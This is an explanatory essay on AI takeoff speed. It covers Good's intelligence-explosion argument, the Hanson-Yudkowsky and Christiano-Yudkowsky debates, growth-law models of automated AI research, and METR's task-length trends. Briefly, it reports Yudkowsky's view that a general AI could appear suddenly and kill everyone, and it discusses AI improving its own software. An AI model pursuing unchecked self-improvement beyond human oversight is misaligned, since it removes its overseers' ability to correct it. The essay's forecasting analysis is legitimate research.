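# What measurement can and cannot settle about the speed of AI takeoff

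## What takeoff speed means and how it came to be argued about

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level usefulness in research to far beyond it. Takeoff speed is how quickly this happens. Some researchers expect it to take months or less, and others expect decades. The difference matters to anyone who would have to respond. A government, for example, could pass laws, run tests and correct its mistakes in ten years, but mostly not in ten weeks. From the 1960s until about 2023, people argued about takeoff speed almost entirely from theory and analogy. Since then, researchers have tried to measure the factors that determine it.

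Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are very large collections of numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the network's outputs come close to what its builders want. The trained network is called a model. Compute is the arithmetic needed to train and run a model, measured in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). It comes from specialised chips that somebody has to manufacture, house and power. AI companies use some of their compute for final training runs, some for serving customers, and some, called experimental compute, for the smaller trial runs from which researchers learn what works.

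Algorithms are the methods that turn compute into a capable model. If last year's methods needed a hundred units of training compute to reach some level of ability and this year's need twenty-five, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold, or doubled twice. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the arrival of advanced AI, uses "software" to mean algorithms, training data and scaffolding, the ordinary programs around a model that let it use tools. The distinction between software and chips matters for speed because making new chips requires factories, while a company can run a better algorithm on the chips it already owns. A software intelligence explosion is runaway progress from better algorithms and data alone, with the stock of chips fixed.

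A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets anyone compare models. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes how benchmarks are biased because they can include only problems that suit a test, and their makers favour answers that a machine can mark right or wrong. Companies also train models by rewarding checkable answers, so scores in coding and mathematics can rise without an equal improvement in other skills, such as choosing worthwhile research questions. This is a good reason not to treat a score as a measure of general progress, but a weaker reason to ignore it, because a large part of AI research is coding.

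### Three quantities under one name

When people call AI progress fast, they may mean that its rate is high, that its rate is rising, or that it takes little time to get from one threshold to another. Takeoff speed refers only to the last. Suppose an index of capability rises ten points every year. AI then needs five years to cross a gap of fifty points. If the index instead rises ten points in the first year, twenty in the second and forty in the third, AI crosses the same gap in two and a half years, and an observer with only the first year's figures could not tell the two cases apart. If the index rises a steady twenty points a year but the thresholds are a hundred points apart, takeoff again takes five years, although progress is twice as fast as in the first case.

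Turning a measured rate into a takeoff speed requires an acceleration and a pair of thresholds, and writers choose very different thresholds. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate 100%. Others measure from AI that triples the output of research labour to AI that outdoes the best human scientists. Both choices are valid, but a takeoff that lasts two years by one definition may not last two years by the other.

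Terms for acceleration are also used inconsistently. In July 2026 two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, complained about the phrase "recursive self-improvement". Some writers use it for any feedback in which a model's abilities help to make better models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI development that runs without people. The two researchers stopped using it as a technical term and asked instead how strong the feedback is, and whether it is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. A company whose programmers work a little faster with AI help already meets the loosest definition, but hardly anything about takeoff follows from that.

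### Good's argument and the debate of 2008

The core argument for a fast takeoff comes from Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (dated 1965 or 1966), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human beings far behind.

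Good described a loop but gave no speed for it. Suppose each generation of machines improves on its parent by half as much as the parent improved on its own. The gains run 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and their total never exceeds 2, so the explosion dies out even though every machine designs a better one. Suppose instead that every gain is the same size and takes half as long as the one before. Then infinitely many generations fit into twice the time of the first. Good's premises are compatible with both outcomes. The explosion requires an assumption like the one the philosopher David Chalmers later named the proportionality thesis, that a given increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

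In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". The posts are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company whose tools are good for improving one another and which plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Hanson counted no more than three episodes of mutual improvement in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

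Hanson also cited a real case. Douglas Engelbart understood by 1962 that computers could be used to make better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that pursued this plan. In 1968 they showed the public the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. By Hanson's account, the tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are not enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

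Yudkowsky's answer relied on what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought Engelbart's group had too little of it and human brains had once had enough. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the term. His complaint was fair, because nobody had a unit for recursivity or a way to say how much would be enough. Engelbart's failure could therefore count either as evidence against rapid self-improvement or as a case with too little recursivity to test it.

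### Returns on reinvested thinking

Five years later Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to supply the missing quantity. He asked about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra mental work an AI gets back if it puts its mental work into getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, but said he was not arguing by analogy. The key number in a reactor is k, the average number of neutrons that one neutron produces through fission. The reaction dies away if k is below one and grows exponentially if k is above one.

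In the Chicago pile, k reached 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi's team shut the reaction down after 28 minutes. The doubling was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, from the decay of fission products. Without them, k was only 0.9946. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. A rise in k of roughly six parts in a thousand would therefore have made the doubling some 1,200 times faster. Fermi could pull out the control rod in careful steps because he understood uranium atoms. If he had only extrapolated from the neutron graph, he would have had no warning that growth could speed up so sharply.

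Yudkowsky then laid out three stances as three values of a metaphorical k.

With k below one there is a fizzle. Most problems get exponentially harder, so effort *w* yields only about log *w*, and reinvesting the yield gives log(*w* + log *w*), which is practically the same number. (With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of effort yield about 6.91, and adding the 6.91 to the effort still yields about 6.91.)

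If k is slightly above one, the result is combustion. AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its gains, and growth gradually speeds up until the economy doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. Yudkowsky attributed this rough view to Hanson and noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

If k is well above one, the result is an intelligence explosion. An AI rewrites its own software or buys more servers, and benefits without waiting for new chip factories. Yudkowsky took this seriously because humans have never been able to use the gains from farming or science to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could do the equivalent.

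Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its return curves and say which of them past observations already rule out. Chess shows what he had in mind and why it is difficult. Exponentially more computing power gives a fixed chess program only linear gains in search depth, and apparently in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. That looks like the kind of return that would make self-improvement fizzle, but chess algorithms had recently been improving much faster than chess hardware. Whether a steady climb in rating is a poor return also depends on how much a rating point is worth, which can't be determined from chess results. The modern literature narrows Yudkowsky's question to a parameter in a growth equation, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input.

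### A test in terms of world output

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test of takeoff speed that uses economic statistics and leaves the mechanism aside. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Otherwise it is fast. He expected a slow takeoff, mainly because it is easier to build a worse version of a thing than a better one, and a somewhat worse version of a transformative AI would itself change the world a great deal. Slow takeoff in this sense means that AI has large effects sooner, well before anyone has a superintelligent system.

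A worked example in the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how sharply growth can accelerate in a "slow" takeoff. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output triples every year. With human output set at 1, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 1 to 3 and the total goes from 2 to 4. Four years earlier, AI output was about 0.01 and the total was barely above 1. The economy therefore roughly doubled in the four years before the one-year doubling, or a little more with ordinary human growth, and the takeoff counts as slow. Yet annual growth over these five years is about 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% and then 100%. If AI output quadrupled each year instead, the one-year doubling would begin when AI output was half of human output. The economy would have grown by only about half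 in the preceding four years, plus any growth in human output, and the takeoff would count as fast.

Yudkowsky objected to using world output to measure takeoff. In a September commentary and conversation, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) went through the 2018 essay almost line by line. Yudkowsky mainly expected world output to stay on trend until a sufficiently general AI appears and everyone dies. Regulation and slow institutions would keep weaker systems from affecting output, however clever they were. He granted that every breakthrough has precursors but denied that this helps, because a precursor can come very shortly before the breakthrough. The Chicago pile, for example, was almost critical an hour before it went critical.

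### Why they could not find a bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to turn this into predictions and mostly failed. Christiano asked whether one can at least measure how fast researchers improve their AI systems. Yudkowsky answered, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" One measure Christiano suggested was algorithmic efficiency, meaning the fall in compute needed for a given task. The other was the quality of output, or even revenue, for a fixed quantity of resources. Yudkowsky thought the first would be cool to measure but not obviously relevant to anything important.

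Christiano and Yudkowsky considered betting on Codex, OpenAI's new code-writing model. Christiano expected its revenue to ramp up to something under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two. Someone who spreads probability that widely loses a little each time progress is smooth, but cannot lose much at any one time. They also considered a bet on whether world output would grow 10% before any catastrophe, but Christiano noticed that Yudkowsky would win only if the world ended, when he could not collect. Christiano came away thinking that they really disagreed about whether there is a threshold at which a system suddenly generalises or its progress becomes self-reinforcing, and that this did not "lead to many prediction differences in advance".

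Two months later they had a result to argue over. EfficientZero learned Atari video games from 100,000 frames of play, and in Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021) Yudkowsky argued that, if the reports were true, it straightforwardly falsified Christiano's view for present-day AI. By an outside estimate, MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system, would have needed about four times as many frames to do as well, even in the version that reused old frames. Christiano pointed out that MuZero had not held the record on this test. He guessed that the previous two years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold jump did not startle him. He also said that few people had been competing on that benchmark, while his claim was about crowded, well-funded fields, which he expected any field close to transformative AI to be. His view would be seriously challenged, he said, if somebody used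 a clever insight to achieve a big application in a field that was not crowded. This was more than either had offered before, though "big" and "crowded" still needed numbers.

The exchanges did produce one firm prediction. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded that he gave under an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky over 16%, to an AI being able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both claimed gold-level results. OpenAI's Alexander Wei, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), said that its model was tested under the same rules as human contestants, and Christiano confirmed that the event had happened. Yudkowsky won, but the result is only modest evidence in his favour. If the figures are taken as 8% and 16%, it doubles the odds for Yudkowsky, so someone who began undecided between the two men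 should end at two to one. The bet was also about how soon AI would master contest mathematics, which bears only indirectly on what happens after AI can do research.

### The case for experiments

By 2025 the debate about takeoff speed included statistics. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, judged that theory, conceptual argument and regressions on messy historical data had yielded much of their value, and that the best next step was to run experiments.

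Ho and Whitfill argued that estimating the returns to research effort requires knowing how much effort went in, and that the usual proxies are counts of published papers or the staff and compute of a single company. Both leave out ideas that come from elsewhere. Language models rely on residual connections, for example, a network design that came largely from work in computer vision. For output, researchers have an average growth rate for software quality and little finer detail. Ho and Whitfill's own estimates of the returns fell on both sides of the threshold between explosive progress and progress that fizzles out.

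They also thought the standard growth model was shaky. Economists designed it for whole economies in which inputs grow by a few per cent a year, but forecasters apply it to a future in which the number of AI researchers might multiply many times over within a few years. The model also doesn't limit how much work can be done in parallel, so a sudden, enormous increase in the workforce would produce unlimited progress almost at once. That is unrealistic because researchers would still have to wait for training runs to finish.

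Experiments can control factors that varied in the historical record. Ho and Whitfill suggested randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers to see how much their discoveries depend on compute. They also suggested testing how much software progress comes from better data, and whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. They acknowledged that a test at the scale of the leading models takes as much compute as training one, which very few organisations have. A reader of their essay objected that it would be more useful to study the real tasks an AI would have to take over and what blocks their automation, such as the amount of data a system needs to learn something new. Small experiments would still narrow the range of answers to some questions, but it is uncertain whether their results would hold at large scale.

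A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of takeoff speed. A measurement can settle a crux only if both sides have said beforehand how likely they think each result is, and their probabilities differ widely. In the olympiad bet, both sides gave probabilities beforehand, but these differed only just enough. The measurement must also be of the thing in dispute, or of something both sides agree is linked to it. Christiano's curve of falling compute failed this condition in 2021 because Yudkowsky did not accept the link. The estimate must be precise enough to show which side of the critical value the answer falls on. And it must hold outside the conditions in which it was measured. Fermi could rely on physics for this, but AI researchers have no comparable theory.

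Some cruxes, called analytic cruxes, cannot meet these conditions because they depend on definitions, deductions or choices of model. One example is whether world output is the right thing to watch. Yudkowsky and Christiano returned to this question several times that night in September, but neither Codex's revenue nor an Atari score could have decided it.

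## The research feedback loop written as an equation

Good did not specify how much each machine improves the next, or how much harder each improvement is to find than the one before. Both quantities appear in a formula that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity. Researchers who study takeoff have since replaced productivity in the formula with algorithmic efficiency. In the simplest version, whether the loop explodes depends on whether one ratio is larger than 1.

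### The Jones growth law

Let *A* stand for algorithmic efficiency and *R* for research input, which for now is the number of researchers. The simplest law makes the yearly gain in *A* proportional to *R*, so if 100 researchers add 10 units of efficiency a year, 200 add 20. Jones's law modifies this in two ways.

Researchers who work at the same time duplicate work and wait for one another's results, so twice as many researchers usually produce less than twice as much. The law accounts for this by raising *R* to a power, λ (lambda), normally between 0 and 1. Doubling the researchers doubles the yearly improvement if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 41% if λ is 0.5.

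Earlier discoveries supply tools and ideas for later ones, but they also use up the easy improvements. The equation combines both effects in one factor, *A* raised to the power 1 − β (beta), where *A* is the efficiency already reached. If β is 0, the yearly improvement is proportional to *A*, so a constant team produces constant percentage growth. If β is 1, the factor is always 1 and the team adds the same amount every year. Adding 10 units is 10% growth when *A* is 100 but 1% when *A* is 1,000. If β were negative, percentage gains would get easier as the field advances.

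The whole law is then

> improvement in A per year = θ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

where θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* states it for software as a growth rate, which comes from dividing both sides by *A*:

> growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

More research input raises the growth rate, but when β is positive, each gain in efficiency lowers it, so a field needs more and more research to keep growing at the same pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found this pattern in industries from farming to semiconductors.

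The returns to software research, *r*, equal λ divided by β. If λ is 1, the law implies that doubling all the research done so far brings 1/β doublings of efficiency, so β = 0.5 gives two doublings and β = 2 gives half a doubling. If λ is smaller and research input grows at a steady rate, the number of doublings is λ/β.

### What changes when AI does the research

Human researchers do not become more numerous because algorithms improve, but AI researchers can. As Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual model, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and these find still better algorithms. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, make the simplest assumption about this, that the amount of research labour is proportional to the level of software.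 Replacing *R* with *A* in the law, and letting θ absorb the constant of proportion, gives

> growth rate of A = θ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, meaning *r* exceeds 1, every gain in efficiency raises the growth rate, and progress accelerates with no help from outside. If *r* equals 1, growth is steady, and if *r* is below 1, growth slows even though AI is doing all the research.

The same equation shows how quickly progress speeds up or slows down. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 1, this factor is 2^(1/r − 1), which is about 0.79 for *r* = 1.5 and about 1.35 for *r* = 0.7. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the doubling times in months are as follows.

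| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second doubling | 16.2 | 12 | 9.5 |
| Third doubling | 21.7 | 12 | 7.6 |
| Fourth doubling | 29.3 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Tenth doubling | 174 | 12 | 1.5 |
| First ten doublings together | 642 | 120 | 52 |

At *r* = 1.5, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into about 58 months. At *r* = 0.7, the tenth doubling alone takes more than 14 years. The cases differ much less over the first two doublings. Over two years, an observer would see two doublings at *r* = 1 and a little more than two at *r* = 1.5, which would be hard to tell apart in noisy data.

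The ratio *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the individual values of λ and β. If λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, *r* is again 1.5, but each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the last, and all the doublings together take about 15 years rather than five. Two forecasters could therefore agree on *r* and still disagree about the length of a takeoff by a factor of three.

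Infinitely many doublings in 58 months can't happen, because software cannot become infinitely efficient. Davidson and Houlden therefore set a ceiling and subtract a constant from *r* at each doubling, chosen so that *r* reaches zero at the ceiling. Suppose that *r* starts at 1.5 and the ceiling is thirty doublings away, a billionfold improvement. Each doubling then lowers *r* by 0.05, so progress accelerates for only the first ten doublings, until *r* falls to 1, and then slows. They subtract a constant for convenience, and nobody knows whether returns decline that way.

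The law also leaves out experimental compute, which does not grow just because algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, make research effort depend on both compute and labour. Davidson and Houlden hold experimental compute constant and give labour a smaller exponent, which lowers *r*. If that exponent is one half, *r* is half what it would be if compute grew in step with labour.

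### Three elasticities multiplied together

Replacing *R* with *A* describes a company in which AI already does all the research. In 2026 people still do much of it, and better algorithms help them only by making models more capable. Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his eight co-authors therefore model the loop in three steps. Better algorithms raise AI capability, more capable AI raises research effort, and more research effort improves algorithms. Each step has an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in one input.

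The return to research is how many percent higher algorithmic efficiency ends up if research effort is one percent higher throughout. In Jones's notation it is λ/β, which is the same as *r*.

The response of research effort to capability is the percentage by which effort rises when models become one percent more capable while the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stay the same.

The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms become one percent more efficient and training compute stays the same.

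Cunningham and colleagues show that progress accelerates by itself if the three numbers multiply to more than 1. The derivation takes a few lines. The growth rate is the yearly improvement divided by *A*, so it can rise only if a one percent gain in *A* raises the yearly improvement by more than one percent. The gain in *A* has a direct effect of 1 − β, the exponent in Jones's law. It also acts through capability and research effort, and this effect equals λ multiplied by the second and third elasticities, here called *e* and *c*. The condition is therefore

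> (1 − β) + λ × e × c > 1

Subtracting 1 − β from both sides leaves λ × e × c > β. Dividing by β, which has to be positive for this step, gives

> (λ/β) × e × c > 1

Suppose that the return to research (*r*) is 1.5, the response of effort (*e*) is 0.2 and the response of capability (*c*) is 2. The product is 0.6, so a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of 0.6%, and the loop dies out even though *r* is well above 1. If AI does all the research and research effort is proportional to efficiency, then *e* × *c* equals 1 and the condition reduces to the old one, that *r* is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration for 2026 puts the product below 1.

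In 2021, Yudkowsky asked what the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress would be. That question matters less here because capability appears in the condition twice, as an output of better algorithms (in *c*) and as an input to research (in *e*). Squaring a capability score doubles *c* and halves *e*, so their product does not change. The scale can therefore be arbitrary, but the score still has to track the abilities that matter for research, and changing the units cannot show whether a benchmark score does.

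The response of research effort to capability is the hardest of the three to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues suggest timing researchers with and without AI, and also reasoning from budgets. Suppose a company spends 10% of its research budget on running AI systems that do research. If an extra dollar there bought more progress than an extra dollar spent on salaries or experiments, the company would move money until the difference disappeared. In a company that spends its money well, one percent more AI research labour should then add about 0.1% to research effort. Multiplying this 0.1 by a second number, which converts a gain in AI capability into an equivalent increase in AI labour, gives the elasticity of research effort to capability. AI companies publish almost nothing about this share of their budgets, and a company still learning how to use its AI systems may be spending far from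 the best amount.

If doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling training compute, researchers can use studies of how capability rises with compute to estimate its elasticity with respect to algorithmic efficiency. That assumption might be false, because some improvements may work only in large training runs. In the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues write down, better algorithms raise capability only until they outrun the available compute. After that, both the elasticity and the product are zero.

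### Reading the return to research from growth rates

Nobody can run history again with one percent more research effort, so λ and β are difficult to observe directly. But the return to research is simply one growth rate divided by another, under one condition. From the Jones law, the growth rate of *A* itself changes at a rate equal to

> λ × (growth rate of research effort) − β × (growth rate of A)

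If algorithmic efficiency grows at a constant rate, this expression is zero, so λ/β, the return to research, equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If effort doubles and efficiency triples every year, the return is ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6. Forethought's case for a software intelligence explosion rests on this comparison, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for research effort.

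Economists call this condition balanced growth. Cunningham and colleagues consider it a reasonable approximation for the past, because algorithmic progress has been smooth, but they do not expect it to hold if AI starts to accelerate research. The ratio of growth rates can then be badly misleading. Suppose λ and β are both 1, so that the true return is 1, and effort and efficiency both double every year. If effort begins to quadruple every year, efficiency will at first keep doubling yearly because it takes time to respond, and the ratio will fall to one half. An analyst would conclude that the return had halved, although it had not changed.

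This may already be happening. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues still used an older, slower growth rate for research effort in their calibration, because AI's share of research spending is probably small and their figure for algorithmic progress dates from 2024. The method therefore works best for years in which AI contributed little to research, which provide the least evidence about a takeoff.

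Research effort also has no natural unit, since it combines people, experiments and AI labour. By the same reasoning about budgets, its growth rate is the average of its inputs' growth rates, weighted by each input's share of spending. If 40% of the money goes to staff and 60% to experimental compute, growth in compute counts one and a half times as much as equal growth in staff. An analyst who counts only staff will overestimate the return to research if compute has grown faster than staff, and underestimate it if compute has grown more slowly.

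### Loops through revenue, chips and data

The analysis so far assumes a fixed number of chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, drops that assumption. In its model, advances in one field of research raise the productivity of research in others, and a richer economy pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together outweigh the diminishing returns in each field.

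An example with two fields shows how loops combine. Suppose that a one percent improvement in software raises the yearly improvement in software by 0.8%, and that the same holds for chips. Progress in either field alone would slow, because 0.8 is below 1. Now suppose that a one percent improvement in either field also raises the yearly improvement in the other by 0.3%. If both fields improve by one percent, the yearly improvement in each rises by 0.8% plus 0.3%, or 1.1%, and progress accelerates in both. For any number of fields, researchers can put these percentages, called elasticities, in a square matrix and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, which is 1.1 in this example. Progress accelerates if the eigenvalue exceeds 1.

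In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, combining full automation of software research with 5% automation in other sectors produced infinite growth within six years. They also found that bottlenecks do not prevent this if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, but much of the disagreement among forecasters is about how fast tasks can be automated. The result is best read as evidence that a weak software loop doesn't rule out an explosion.

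Cunningham and colleagues analyze the feedback loops that involve revenue. A more capable model earns more, the extra revenue buys training compute, and the compute produces a still more capable model. This loop can accelerate progress even if nobody finds a better algorithm. Revenue also pays for experiments and for running AI researchers. Like other economists before them, they include data, because a growing economy produces more data, which makes models more capable. The same equations can describe a whole economy or a single company, and the loop is clearly already operating within companies.

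The extra loops add five elasticities to estimate, by Cunningham and colleagues' count, including the response of output to capability. For a single company, that would be the extra budget that a more capable model brings in. This is hard to observe because much of the money AI companies spend comes from investors, who base their funding on what they expect.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds of each loop sustaining acceleration on its own: about 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These odds are judgements, not estimates from data. Chip production is the loop most likely to accelerate, but it could also be the slowest to do so because it requires new factories. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the larger economic loops to be slower, which is one reason they leave those loops out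 of their calibration.

### Why full automation does not imply an explosion

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish several ideas that Good's argument combines. AI research is automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. It may still not be automated, because companies are slow to change or the law requires people to be involved. Self-sustaining acceleration is a condition on the growth rate. An intelligence explosion, in their strict sense, means capability goes to infinity in a finite time.

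An *r* below 1 rules out a self-sustaining acceleration but not a fast takeoff, since the one-off jump from automation may be enough to cross the thresholds in question. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which raises research labour 900-fold. If λ is 0.3, software progress becomes about 7.7 times as fast, and a doubling that used to take 12 months takes 1.6 months. With *r* = 0.7, each later doubling takes about 9% longer than the one before. The first ten doublings still take only two years, compared with ten years at the old speed, and it takes about 23 doublings for progress to fall back to that speed.

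Research can also accelerate without full automation, because the product of the three elasticities can exceed 1 while people still do part of the work. But the product may not stay above 1. If AI cannot do some necessary part of research, such as judging which questions are worth asking, a fixed number of people must do it, and extra capability adds less and less to research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using 50 units of compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement in that process cuts the total from 100 units to 55, and a thousandfold improvement cuts it to just over 50. However much AI improves that process, overall efficiency can at most double. Some parts of the work also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half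 of a chip's capacity can run at most twice as fast.

Even a lasting acceleration could be narrow. The loop only needs AI to get better at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the result. AI may do so without improving as much at the harder-to-check work that most of the economy depends on. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude from a review of growth theory that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one by itself. An AI company could therefore meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration when takeoff had hardly begun by Davidson's 2023 thresholds, which weight cognitive tasks by their economic value.

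## What task-length and benchmark trends show

In the growth equation, better algorithms speed up research by making models more capable. Telling whether this loop is getting faster therefore requires a measure of capability, and most of the public argument relies on two. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks.

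### How METR builds a time horizon

METR's current suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained and can be scored pass or fail by a program. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) For tasks with no reliable human time, METR uses a value supplied by an expert. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of such tasks at 29%.

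Each model then attempts every task, usually six to eight times. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

> chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and about a tenth if β is 0.6.

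A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human experts, and models usually finish them much faster. The 50% success rate behind it is an average across tasks, so a model's chance on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. METR reports that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed had no prior knowledge of the code, so the human times reflect someone new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day.

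### One series, several doubling times

The table gives METR's 50% horizons for some of the leading models. The first four rows come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), which introduced the current suite that January. METR calculated the Opus 4.6 figure after correcting a mistake in the method.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
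| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | measured spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

From the data available in January, METR calculated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 (about 3.6-fold growth a year), 131 days for models since 2023 (about 7-fold), and 89 days for models since 2024 (about 17-fold). Two later estimates fall between the 131-day and 89-day figures. The UK AI Security Institute's "How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?" (May 2026) gave 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, and Anthropic's "When AI builds itself" (June 2026) gave roughly four months, or 8-fold growth a year.

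Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of doubling rate. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. Models would reach a month-long horizon in about two years at the slowest rate, 16 months at the middle one and 11 months at the fastest.

Starting the fit at a later date gives a shorter doubling time because the points curve upwards even on a log scale, where steady exponential growth is a straight line. That could be real acceleration, but a later start also leaves fewer models to fit. METR re-estimated only 14 models with the new suite, and 11 of them were record-holders.

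The estimated trend also depends on which tasks are used. When METR switched from its old task suite to a new one, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. Task-length estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that the two suites therefore measure slightly different things.

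The correction of March 2026 changed the trend less than it changed the horizons of individual models. METR (2026) explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* that the fitting procedure had included a penalty that flattened every curve by pushing its slope, β, towards zero. This raised the horizons of the strongest models and tended to lower those of the weakest. Removing the penalty cut recent horizons by up to 20%. GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 are about 6.5 doublings apart, and a 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling, so the average doubling time between them increases by only about 5%.

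An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with several treatments of the uncertain human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% under each treatment, while the horizons changed by up to a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

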